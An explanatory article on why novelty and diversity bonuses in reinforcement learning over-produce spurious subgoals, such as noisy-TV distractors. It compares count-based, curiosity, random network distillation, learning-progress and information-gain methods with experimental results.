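# Spurious subgoals in reinforcement learning: how novelty and diversity objectives over-produce them

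## Subgoals, sparse rewards and what makes a subgoal spurious

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In some tasks the reward is so rare that trial and error never finds it, so a common approach is to have the agent set itself subgoals, which are easier to reach, and practise those first. Many agents choose subgoals that are new or different from one another, because judging this requires no knowledge of the task. But a subgoal can be new and different from the others yet useless for the task, and an agent can spend most of its practice on such subgoals.

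### The learning loop and the sparse reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes learning as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The environment then moves to a new state, a reward function assigns the step a number, and the loop repeats. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected total reward. Researchers usually discount later rewards, so a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value, with γ a little below 1.

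In a grid world, a toy environment made of square cells, an agent can move up, down, left or right. Suppose the grid is a room with a key in one cell and a locked door in one wall. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it and opens the door by walking into it with the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is nonzero only when the agent completes the task or a rare part of it.

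An untrained agent can reach a sparse reward only by chance. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from four actions, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. A random attempt succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 10¹² tries. A simulator running a thousand attempts a second would take about 35 years on average to succeed once. Until then, every attempt scores zero, so the agent can't tell a nearly correct attempt from a bad one.

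Reaching the key is easier than that calculation suggests, because many routes lead to it and the agent can undo a wrong step. A random walk with unlimited time will get there reasonably soon. If each attempt has a tight time limit, success becomes very unlikely again.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give a cleaner example. The agent faces a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent must match a random target row. With 40 bits there are 2⁴⁰ possible rows. Their deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action, solved the task only up to 13 bits. They add that exploration bonuses do not help here, because the agent already visits plenty of different states and there are too many to cover.

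A subgoal after the tenth choice cuts the search from about a trillion tries to about two million. The agent reaches the subgoal by chance about once in 4¹⁰ tries, roughly a million, learns to return to it, and then searches for the remaining ten choices from there, which takes another million. With a subgoal after every fifth choice, the total falls to about 4,100. These totals assume that learning to return takes few tries and, more importantly, that the subgoal is on the way to the door. A subgoal ten choices away in another direction takes the same million tries to find and leaves the agent no closer to the door.

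Bottlenecks, small regions an agent must pass through to reach larger ones, are the natural subgoals. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives a key and a doorway as examples. *DISCOVER* (2025) provides some direct evidence that choosing intermediate targets matters. It compared its own method of directed subgoal selection with exploration methods that choose no intermediate goals. The curiosity-driven methods explored faster than the other baselines, but none reached the target task within the allowed number of episodes, even in the simpler environments. Because the comparison is between whole systems, the difference cannot be attributed to the subgoals alone. Subgoals may not be necessary at all, since *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) reports that skills and exploration emerged when the agent trained on one fixed, distant goal.

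### Options, goal-conditioned policies and hindsight

An agent needs a way to store what it has learned about reaching a subgoal. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) proposed the option, a learned or hand-written skill that the agent can use as if it were a single long action. An option has a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping condition, which is the probability of stopping in each state. The paper gives the example of opening a door. The option is available wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. In the grid world, "fetch the key" could start from any cell in the room and stop on the key's cell. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls this the most widely used formalism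 for extended actions.

A separate policy for every subgoal becomes unwieldy when there are thousands of them. A goal-conditioned policy is a single policy that takes the current subgoal as an extra input, so the same network can direct the agent to the key or to the far corner. What the network learns about reaching one cell can carry over to neighbouring cells, but practice on one goal can also interfere with another. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code for the target together with a function that measures progress towards it. Klissarov and colleagues regard the differences between options, skills and goal-conditioned policies as mostly superficial, which is true when the question is which targets an agent picks.

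Goal-conditioned policies also make it possible to learn from failure. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player who shoots wide of the net. The shot failed, but it would have been a good one had the net stood further to the right. Their method, hindsight relabelling, puts this into practice:

1. The agent tries for a subgoal, say the key, and ends up in some other cell.
2. It stores the attempt in memory as a failure to reach the key.
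3. It stores a second copy, with the cell it actually reached written in as the goal and the rewards recalculated to match.
4. It trains on both copies.

The trick is valid because the goal affects only what the agent does, not how the environment responds. It requires a learning algorithm that can use data from a policy other than the one being trained. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that the usual form of the trick also assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that a known function maps each state to the goal it achieves.

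With relabelling, the same deep Q-network solved the bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. On small problems the gain is mainly speed. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) used 8 bits, where agents without relabelling also learned excellent policies. One version with relabelling learned such policies more than 400 training batches earlier, but they got worse with further training.

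Relabelling only teaches the agent to return to places it has already been. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) argues that it therefore cannot solve the sparse-reward problem at the root, because random exploration still has to reach the task's goal, and the odds of that fall exponentially with distance. Relabelling works on the 50-bit task, even though no agent finds a particular 50-bit row by luck, because every bit works in the same way and practice on some rows carries over to all the others. Practice does not carry over like this to the key and the door, because an agent can walk to sixty different cells without learning what happens when it brings a key to a door.

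### Nomination and selection

The subgoal generator is the part of the learner that supplies subgoals. Its two jobs are nomination, which determines the set of candidates, and selection, which determines which candidate the agent pursues next. Colas and colleagues likewise separate how an agent represents and generates goals from how it prioritizes them.

*Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that illustrates the split between nomination and selection. It starts from a huge, easily generated list of possible targets. For NetHack, a text-heavy dungeon game, a naive list contains one target for every word that might appear in the game's messages. The system first removes the implausible targets, then samples from the rest with unequal probabilities. Building and pruning the list is nomination, and the weighted sampling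 is selection.

Nominating subgoals and selecting among them can go wrong independently. A generator that nominates every pair of row and column numbers in a grid will include cells inside walls, however well it selects afterwards. Another may nominate only valid cells and still send the agent to the same useless one nine times out of ten. Nomination is hard because the space of possible options is immense, as Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) put it. They add that existing discovery methods do not take into account how the agent will later use the options in planning.

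Most generators use novelty or diversity for at least one of the jobs. The two differ, though people often treat them as the same thing. A novelty bonus is an extra reward that the agent gives itself for each observation, and it is larger when the observation is less familiar. The agent can compute it immediately from the current observation and its record of past ones. A diversity objective scores a whole distribution of states, goals or skills, not a single visit, and favours a wide spread. Ten skills that each end in a different part of the grid score well on such an objective, while ten that all end at the key score badly, even though the key is where the agent needs to go.

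Novelty and diversity objectives overlap in practice, because an agent that keeps seeking unfamiliar states will also spread out its visits. In their pure form, neither includes a term for the task, so neither distinguishes a key that the task requires from a bare patch of floor that the agent has visited equally often.

### Three kinds of spurious subgoal

A subgoal is spurious if it does not help the agent learn the task because it is unreachable, uncontrollable or irrelevant. Suppose the grid world also contains a sealed room behind one wall, a television and an empty corner. The agent cannot reach the sealed room. It can see the television from every cell but cannot control the picture, which changes at random at each step. It can reach the corner, but the corner is irrelevant to the task because it is at the far end of the main room, away from both the key and the door.

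| Subgoal | Reachable? | Controllable? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | yes | yes | yes |
| One particular picture on the television | yes | no | no |
| A cell in the sealed room | no | no | no |
| The empty far corner | yes | yes | no |

A subgoal is reachable if some policy gets the agent there from where it is now, even if the agent has not yet learned that policy. A cell behind the locked door is reachable because a policy can fetch the key first. No policy can reach a cell in the sealed room, but the cell can still enter the candidate set because its row and column numbers look like any others.

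A subgoal is controllable if the agent's actions change how likely it is to occur. The picture on the television will turn up sooner or later whatever the agent does, so an agent that seeks it and an agent that avoids it will see it equally often. Bagaria and colleagues draw the same line with everyday cases: pigs cannot fly, so a flying pig is unreachable, while sunny weather does come along but is nobody's to command. (The sealed cell fails this test as well, trivially, because its probability is zero under every policy.)

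Uncontrollable targets are especially awkward for hindsight relabelling. Suppose the goal code includes the picture on a screen that the agent can't control. Relabelling then stores each attempt as a success at reaching whatever picture was showing when it ended, and the agent trains on steps that had no effect on the picture.

The far corner is harder to rule out because the agent can reach it and can choose whether to go there. A subgoal is relevant if learning to reach it makes the task quicker to learn, and the corner is irrelevant only because the key is elsewhere. If the key were in the corner, the corner would be the best subgoal in the room. Relevance therefore depends on the task as well as the subgoal, whereas reachability and controllability depend only on how the environment works.

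Before the first reward, the agent often has no evidence about which subgoals are relevant. Bagaria and colleagues score each surviving candidate by adding a novelty term to the average task reward the agent received when it achieved that candidate. Until some reward arrives, the reward term is zero for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on novelty. Even afterwards, picking up the key still gives no immediate reward, so judged by average reward, the key looks no more relevant than the corner. Klissarov and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that discovering the useful structure of a task can take more interaction than solving the task would have.

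Even sensible subgoals can slow learning. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) used a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with the only reward in the room diagonally opposite the start. They gave the agent four perfect options, each of which took it to a different doorway from anywhere in the grid. Doorways are sensible subgoals in such a grid, yet the agent that had these options from the beginning did worst of the four they compared, and worse than an agent with no options. Whenever it picked an option while exploring at random, it ended up back at a doorway, at least five steps from the reward. The same options sped up learning when the agent received them only after 20 episodes, or when they could not start in the room with the reward. By the definition above, a doorway was relevant or irrelevant depending on when and where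 the agent could aim for it, so relevance is hard to judge in advance from a map of the rooms alone.

### Over-representation

Some spurious subgoals are unavoidable, and an agent that occasionally tries one loses little. Over-representation is a more serious problem. Spurious subgoals are over-represented when their share of the agent's practice exceeds their share of the distinct places or events it could aim for. Practice here means steps of interaction with the environment, because sample efficiency is measured in steps.

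Suppose a coarse map of the grid world lists ten possible subgoals: the key, the door, two cells on the route between them, the television, the far corner and four cells of the sealed room. The last six, or 60%, are spurious. If the agent spends 60% of its steps on those six, it wastes much of its time, but no more than if it split its practice evenly across all ten. If it spends 90% of its steps on them, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.5, and something in the generator is biased towards them.

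The factor depends on how one counts. The list above treats the television as one event, but a generator that works from raw images may nominate every picture as a separate candidate, and a thousand pictures would far outnumber the other nine entries. The television's large share of practice looks proportionate if each picture counts separately, and the excess is visible only if the television counts once. Counting it once is more useful because the pictures do not differ in anything the agent could act on, but whoever measures over-representation has to fix the list before training starts.

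The problem has no settled name. Bagaria and colleagues describe implausible proto-goals and agents that over-explore, Jong and colleagues describe pathological exploration, and "noisy TV" has become a nickname for subgoals the agent can't control. *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) refers to a bad or useless subgoal and, unusually, adds one on purpose. The added subgoal was a random instruction, given to an agent that followed three subgoals at once. Performance dropped but stayed satisfactory. This suggests that an agent can tolerate one bad subgoal in three, but it is little evidence of how an agent would perform if its generator kept producing more of them.

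## Which states novelty bonuses keep rewarding

A novelty bonus should fade with repetition, so that after a few visits to an empty corner the agent has little reason to return. Over-representation starts with the states where the bonus does not fade. A generator that turns high-bonus states into subgoals will keep choosing these states, however often the agent has visited them.

The agent usually learns from the sum r = e + βb, where e is the task reward, b is the bonus and β is the bonus's weight. While e stays at zero, the bonus is the only reward, so any flaw in it directly affects the agent's behaviour.

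### Counts and pseudocounts

The simplest bonus counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is

b(s) = 1/√N(s).

A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) justifies the square root on the grounds that the agent's uncertainty about a state's rewards and transitions also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. It also cites a proof that an agent whose bonus fades as fast as 1/N explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

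Counting works only if states repeat. Suppose the television in the grid world has 20 pixels, each black or white at random, and the agent counts whole observations, including the picture. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible pictures, so after 10,000 steps in front of the screen, the next picture still has a 99% chance of being new. The agent earns a total bonus of almost 10,000 over those steps, compared with just under 200 for the same number of steps on a bare cell with no view of the screen.

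Whether this traps the agent depends on where the agent can see the screen. If the screen is visible from every cell, every observation is new, so the bonus is about equally high everywhere and doesn't steer the agent. If the screen is visible from only one corner, the bonus there is fifty times as high as anywhere else, and the agent stays there. The bonus fails to guide exploration in both cases, but only the second produces over-representation.

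*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of the first case. The experiments used MiniHack, a suite of small tasks built on NetHack, where each observation includes a count of the time steps so far. One tested method, NovelD, multiplies its bonus by a factor that is 1 the first time an observation appears in an episode and 0 after that. The count never repeats within an episode, so the factor was always 1. NovelD had done well on simpler grid worlds without a clock, but it failed completely on the first two MiniHack tasks examined. The factor matters, because removing it from NovelD and two similar methods made all three fail even on a simple grid world.

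An obvious fix is to count only part of the observation. When Henaff and colleagues counted only the agent's position, NovelD did very well on the nine navigation tasks and failed on all seven tasks that required a skill, such as using a magical object. Counting only the game's text messages gave the opposite pattern. In the grid world, counting positions would make the television harmless, but it would also treat standing at the door with and without the key as the same state. Choosing what to count therefore requires some knowledge of the task, which a novelty bonus was supposed to make unnecessary.

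Their own method, E3B, replaces the count with a formula that works on continuous features. If φ(s) is a vector of features of the state, the bonus is

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the earlier states in the episode, and the small term λI keeps the matrix invertible. The bonus is large when φ(s) points in a direction that the earlier states rarely covered. If every state had its own feature, the formula would reduce to roughly 1/N(s). E3B beat the other methods over all 16 MiniHack tasks without anyone choosing by hand what to count.

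E3B's bonus and NovelD's extra factor both reset every episode, which is another reason a bonus may not fade. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) points out that a bonus computed over the agent's lifetime shrinks greatly during training, while an episodic one does not. With a purely episodic bonus, the empty corner is new again in every episode throughout training. On MiniHack, multiplying the two bonuses worked better than adding them. As the lifetime bonus approaches zero, so does the product, while the sum becomes mostly the episodic bonus.

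The pseudocount of Bellemare and colleagues offers a different way round the lack of repeats. It uses a density model, which assigns each observation a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of observation x now, and ρ′ its probability after the model trains on x once more. If the model behaved like a table of counts, these would be N̂/n and (N̂ + 1)/(n + 1) for some count N̂ and total n. Solving the two equations gives

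N̂(x) = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If observing x once more barely changes the probability the model assigns to it, the model had already learned x well, and the pseudocount is high. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudocount for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew with repeated crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with traps and very rare rewards, an agent with a pseudocount bonus learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

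The pseudocount for the television's pictures depends on the density model. After n random pictures, a model that tracks each of the 20 pixels separately gives black and white equal odds on every pixel. One more picture raises the probability of each pixel's observed colour by a factor of about 1 + 1/n. The probability of the whole picture rises by a factor of about 1 + 20/n, so the pseudocount is about n/20. After 10,000 pictures, the pseudocount is about 500 even for a picture the agent has never seen, and the bonus has fallen to about 0.045. A model that memorised whole pictures would reproduce the raw count and the trap that comes with it.

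*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists two other conditions the density model must meet: seeing an observation must not make it less probable, and the model's learning rate must decay over time. Without this decay, the bonus may never fade to zero. For example, if a model moves a fixed 1% of the way towards each new observation, the formula gives N̂ = 99ρ. The pseudocount can then never exceed 99, so the bonus never drops below about 0.1, even for a state the agent has visited a million times.

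### Curiosity as prediction error

A curiosity bonus measures how badly the agent predicts what happens next. The inputs are the current observation x, the action a and the next observation x′. A forward model f predicts the features of x′, and the bonus is the squared error:

b = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

The forward model trains on everything the agent sees, so its error on familiar transitions falls, and the bonus falls too. Unlike a count-based bonus, this bonus can fade at states the agent has never visited, provided those states follow rules the model has already learned.

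Some prediction error never goes away. The best prediction for a random black-or-white pixel is one half, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. If the television has 20 such pixels, an agent with a perfect model still receives a bonus of 5 at every step in front of it, while the bonus on bare floor falls to zero. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that, even with a perfect model, the expected bonus equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can find. The paper adds that a weak model or a restricted view of the environment can cause the same problem without any true randomness.

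Which states keep earning a bonus depends heavily on the features φ. Predicting raw pixels did badly in every game where features were compared, and inverse dynamics features did better. These come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took from the observations before and after a step, so they keep only what helps with that prediction. A television that changes by itself doesn't help, so the features can leave it out. If the agent has a button that changes the channel, a new picture shows that the agent pressed it, so training encourages the features to include the screen.

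An experiment in this 2018 study made the noisy TV a standard test. Agents trained on curiosity alone had done surprisingly well. With inverse dynamics features, they scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games and did not show the predicted attraction to randomness. To produce that attraction, the researchers put a television in a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room farthest from the start, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse dynamics features and the features of an untrained random network, though in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the reward reliably. Newer tests still use this design, although the agents are old.

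### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) was an attempt to keep prediction error as a novelty bonus without rewarding randomness. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error, and only the first, too few similar examples, is related to novelty. The others are randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and training that fails to find the best model.

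RND therefore changes the prediction problem. A target network g has random weights that never change, and a second network ĝ trains to imitate it on the observations the agent collects. The bonus is the imitation error:

b(x′) = ‖ĝ(x′) − g(x′)‖².

Random network distillation (RND) trains a predictor to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialized target network. Both networks receive only the new observation, so the predictor neither uses the action nor forecasts the next observation. The same observation always has the same target output, and a predictor with a suitable architecture can in principle match it exactly. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" concludes that RND therefore avoids prediction errors caused by a random target or by a predictor that cannot represent the target.

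"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" uses a predictor's error as its novelty bonus. To check that this error tracks familiarity, the paper trains a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had trained on, the lower its error on new ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

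The argument covers randomness in the target but not in the input. Each new picture on the television has a definite target output, but the predictor has never trained on that picture. Its error therefore comes from the first cause, too few similar examples, and the television keeps showing new pictures. The bonus fades only if the predictor learns to imitate the target on random pictures it has not seen.

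*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes two flaws in RND that occur even without a noisy television. At the start of training, the bonus varies across equally new states because the outputs of two random networks differ more on some inputs than on others by chance. The bonus becomes inconsistent again after many updates to the predictor.

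In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested RND in a maze where the agent carries a television. The agent's task is to find a red box. Besides moving and turning, it can choose to watch the television, which shows a new image of white noise each time. RND gave its highest bonuses to the noise, above those for seeing the box.

One proposed remedy is to reward surprise novelty, where surprise means the whole vector of prediction errors, not just its length. A memory stores recent surprises from the same episode. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, uses this memory to reconstruct the current surprise, and the bonus is the reconstruction error. A large surprise of a familiar kind should therefore earn little, which is intended to make white noise unrewarding.

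The repair worked only in part. The agent watched less television and the bonus for noise fell, but noise still earned the highest bonus of anything in the maze. The agent's average return was 0.9, only slightly more than the 0.85 for an agent with no bonus. Every other bonus in the comparison did worse than no bonus.

### Rewarding the fall in error

The remedies so far change what the agent predicts or counts. Another approach, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, keeps the prediction but bases the bonus on learning progress. If e₁ is the model's error on an event before new information arrives and e₂ is the error afterwards, the learning progress is e₁ − e₂. A television causes large errors that do not shrink, so it should earn no bonus, and neither should a corner the agent already predicts perfectly.

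Progress is harder to measure than to define. The method that takes the least compute is to calculate the error on the latest transition, train the model on that transition for one step, and calculate the error again. On the television, this method shows progress where there is none. The training step moves the prediction towards the picture just seen, so the error on that picture drops, even though the next picture will be different and the model has learned nothing useful.

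Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, propose a steadier measure. They start from the model's improvement on every transition the agent has ever visited, added up over the whole of training. Without discounting, most terms in that sum cancel. What remains for each visit is the error at the time minus the error the model will have on the same transition when training ends. The agent cannot know that final error, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

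b = (current error) − (critic's estimate of the error that will remain).

The critic trains on the error measured just after each update. It averages over many visits and over similar states, so one lucky picture has little effect. Its task is also easier than the main model's, because it only has to learn how hard a state is to predict.

They tested this on a 30 × 30 grid where every cell shows a picture of 200 black-or-white pixels. Each cell in the left, learnable half always shows the same picture, while cells in the right, noisy half show a random picture on every visit. The model predicts the picture from the cell's row and column. The agent starts just inside the noisy half and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives averages over five runs. The error covers only the learnable half, and a model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would score 7.07. The last column is the share of steps the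 agent spends in the noisy half late in training.

| Bonus | Final error | Late steps in the noisy half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 100% |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 | 98.7% |
| Visit count per cell | 5.59 | 41.3% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 67.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 57.4% |
| RND, given the row and column | 2.22 | 47.2% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 | 68.0% |
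| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 29.1% |
| Critic told the true noise level | 1.74 | 4.7% |

Noisy cells make up half of the grid, and the last column shows how over-represented they are. With raw prediction error, they received twice their share of visits, the most this grid allows. The two RND rows are the clearest evidence in the table because they use the same bonus and differ only in its input. The agent spread its visits almost evenly when RND received the cell's coordinates, but spent nearly all its time in noisy cells when RND received the picture. This confirms that a deterministic target does not protect RND from random inputs.

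A method's visits late in training are a poor guide to how good its model is. Counting visits per cell kept the agent out of the noisy half more than random movement did, but left more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this error to the time the agent spent on noisy cells, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because random movement spent more time there and did better. The lookup-table critic had a low error even though it spent 68% of its late steps in the noisy half, perhaps because it had little left to learn by then.

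The neural critic was also the fastest. Its model's error dropped below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND with coordinates. It still spent 29% of its late steps on noise, while the version that knew the true noise level spent under 5%. Early in training, the critic's estimate also rose for the learnable cells, because the main model's errors there were still large. A pattern that is slow to learn therefore looks like noise for a while and loses part of its bonus. The method has been tested only on this grid, where random movement does unusually well because no walls stand between the start and the learnable half.

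### Learning progress monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tried a similar idea in richer environments. Their method, learning progress monitoring, compares the current model with its own previous version:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. It updates at fixed intervals.
2. An error model learns how large the previous version's error typically was for a given observation and action.
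3. The bonus is the error model's estimate minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale.

On the television, the old and new versions of the model are equally wrong on average, so the bonus averages zero. The error model matters because a single old error could be high or low by luck. A comparison with one sampled earlier model can provably be negative even when the model has learned something.

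They also prove that their bonus is zero exactly when the agent gains no information about the dynamics, and otherwise has a lower bound proportional to that gain. The proof assumes Gaussian noise that is equally strong everywhere. A television in one room makes the noise uneven, and black-or-white pixels make it non-Gaussian, so only experiments support the method for the noisy TV.

The simplest experiment used two transitions between images of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by the same zero, and a one was followed by a random image of some digit from two to nine. The new bonus fell to about zero for both transitions within roughly 150 training steps. A competing bonus, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and was higher for the random transition in the meantime. Another, EDT, rewards observations that are far from those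 already seen in the episode, and it stayed higher for the random transition throughout.

Results were less clear in a 3D maze with 2,176 possible positions. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, the agent using learning progress visited 1,434 positions, more than any rival. It also led, with 1,340, when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, EDT was slightly ahead, with 1,276 positions to about 1,269 for learning progress, a figure inferred from the reported average across the three settings. The learning-progress agent thus covered more of the maze with the flickering wall than without noise. The wall is very unlikely to have helped, so small differences between methods in this maze deserve little weight.

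The third test was MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The states were divided into 100 bins, and the measure was how many bins the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Bonus | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
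| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Curiosity with inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise reduced exploration least with the learning progress bonus, but four of the six other bonuses explored more than it did when there was no noise. Its lead under noise is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 points between the five runs and disagreement came within 6 points of it. Inverse dynamics curiosity fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Its features keep whatever reveals the agent's action, so one would expect them to keep the noise when the action triggers it.

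### A television that changes only when the agent acts

Disagreement, the runner-up on noisy MountainCar, trains several models on the same data from different random starting weights and sets the bonus by how far their predictions differ, so it doesn't need to estimate noise. In unfamiliar places, the predictions differ because little data constrains the models. In familiar places, they match because they are all correct. In front of the television, they also converge because each model learns to predict the average picture, so the bonus fades even though every prediction is wrong.

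Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, build on this. Their agent learns a model of the environment and plans in it, imagining 15 steps at a time. Plain disagreement scores each imagined step separately. A plan that approaches the same unknown junction on all 15 steps collects the bonus 15 times, though the first visit would have taught the agent most of what there was to learn. Conditional information gain removes the repeats. The bonus for step t is

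b(t) = log(K(t,t) + σ²d − R(t)).

K(t,t) is the disagreement at step t. R(t) is the part of that disagreement that earlier steps of the same plan already account for, and the method calculates it from how similar the models' disagreements are at different steps. σ²d is an estimate of the noise, where d is the number of dimensions in the prediction, and it keeps tiny disagreements from affecting the bonus. When step t probes something new, R(t) is near zero and the agent gets the full bonus, but the bonus drops to the noise level when step t repeats an earlier step.

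The test reuses the button from the 2018 maze. In two of the grid-world tasks, the floor around the agent changes to random colours whenever the agent uses its "drop" action, which does nothing for the task. In a third, a coloured orb changes instead. The agent controls when the colours change but not which colours appear. The colour change is spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, but it is harder to rule out than the television in the corner because the agent can cause it, so a check for controllability alone would not reject it.

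The agents received no task reward, and exploration was measured by how often they happened to complete each task. With the distractor, RND, curiosity with inverse dynamics features and E3B all fell to almost no successes on all three tasks, while plain disagreement and conditional information gain kept succeeding. E3B, whose features also come from inverse dynamics, had solved the time counter problem in MiniHack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to E3B, because it was designed for whole episodes and here it had only 15 imagined steps. A product of E3B and disagreement failed on the same tasks, although products of lifetime and episodic bonuses had worked best on MiniHack.

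Conditional information gain outperformed plain disagreement on all three noisy grid tasks. Both use the same five models, so the improvement comes from how conditional information gain computes the bonus. In a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could recolour the walls at will, the robot covered nearly as much ground with conditional information gain as it did without this distractor, but its coverage fell with plain disagreement.

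The method did not perform best in every environment. In a button puzzle where pressing the centre button also recoloured the robot, the product of E3B and disagreement reached more configurations than any other method, and more than it had reached without the recolouring. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the plan's length, so it is trivial for 15 steps but may be prohibitive for hundreds. The method also needs a learned model to plan in, so its results provide little evidence about agents that learn directly from long episodes.

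The other losses occurred without any noise. On the hardest grid task, which involved hidden keys and blocked doors, APT, a diversity objective over visited states, had about twice as many successes. This shows that rewarding spread can work when it suits the task. Across tasks, however, APT and E3B had the widest spread of visits, and only APT on this one task gained a clear advantage from it. In the button puzzle without the distractor, APT reached about as many configurations as conditional information gain, but it pressed roughly ten times as many buttons to do so.

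## How novel states become subgoals

A novelty bonus scores every visited state, but a subgoal generator has to pick a few of those states as targets. It also needs a way to test whether the agent has reached a target, because the exact observation may never come up again. Some generators accept a state only after several high scores at the same place, while others accept the highest-scoring state from a single run.

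### Relative novelty and gateways

A state can be rarely visited without leading anywhere, like the empty far corner of the grid world. Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked instead for access states, which let the agent enter a region it otherwise seldom reaches. Their examples are a doorway, an elevator and an airport.

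Their method compares how familiar the states are just before and just after each visit. It counts visits only since the last reset, typically the start of the episode, because a region needs to be new to the agent recently, not new in its whole life. If n̄ is the average number of visits over a set of states, the novelty of the set is 1/√n̄. The relative novelty of a state is the novelty of the states from that one onwards, divided by the novelty of the states before it, which simplifies to

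relative novelty = √(n̄ before / n̄ after).

In the experiments, each side covered seven transitions. Suppose the agent has visited each cell of one room about nine times and then walks through a doorway into a room it has not entered this episode. The score is √(9/1) = 3. If the agent instead walks into the far corner and out again, the cells before and after the corner are about equally familiar, so the score is near 1.

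A doorway does not score highly on every visit, because the agent often crosses back into a familiar room or turns round. Şimşek and Barto measured this with 1,000 random walks, each of 1,000 steps, through a grid of two rooms. The doorway scored above 2 on 7.1% of visits and the other cells on 0.56%. One high score is therefore weak evidence, since ordinary cells are so much more numerous. The method keeps a tally for each state and accepts it as a subgoal when n₁, the number of high scores among its n scores, is large enough. With their settings, the rule works out as

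n₁ > 0.026n + 3.5.

A state needs at least four high scores to qualify. On average, a doorway reaches the threshold after about 80 visits, while an ordinary cell falls further below it with every visit. The threshold's constants depend on the two measured rates and on the judgements that ordinary states outnumber access states 100 to 1 and that a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss. Şimşek and Barto defend the second judgement by arguing that arbitrary subgoals do "considerable harm", because the agent keeps going to them until it learns that they are worthless.

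The strict rule worked well in two of the three test environments. In the two-room grid, the method found 1.6 subgoals per run, and 96% of them lay within two steps of the doorway. The rates came from this same grid, so it is an easy test. In a taxi task, where the agent collects and delivers a passenger, 96% of the subgoals were access states or one step from completing a subtask.

The result was messier in the six-room grid, which has six doorways. The method found 15.3 subgoals per run, of which 30% were doorways and 24% were one step away from one. The other 46%, about seven per run, were stray subgoals, which outnumbered the grid's doorways. The agent still learned far faster than a plain learner. One possible reason is that each option could start only from states the agent had recently passed through on its way to the subgoal. An option leading to a stray subgoal was therefore available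 in only part of the grid, whereas the doorway options that slowed learning for Jong and colleagues could start anywhere.

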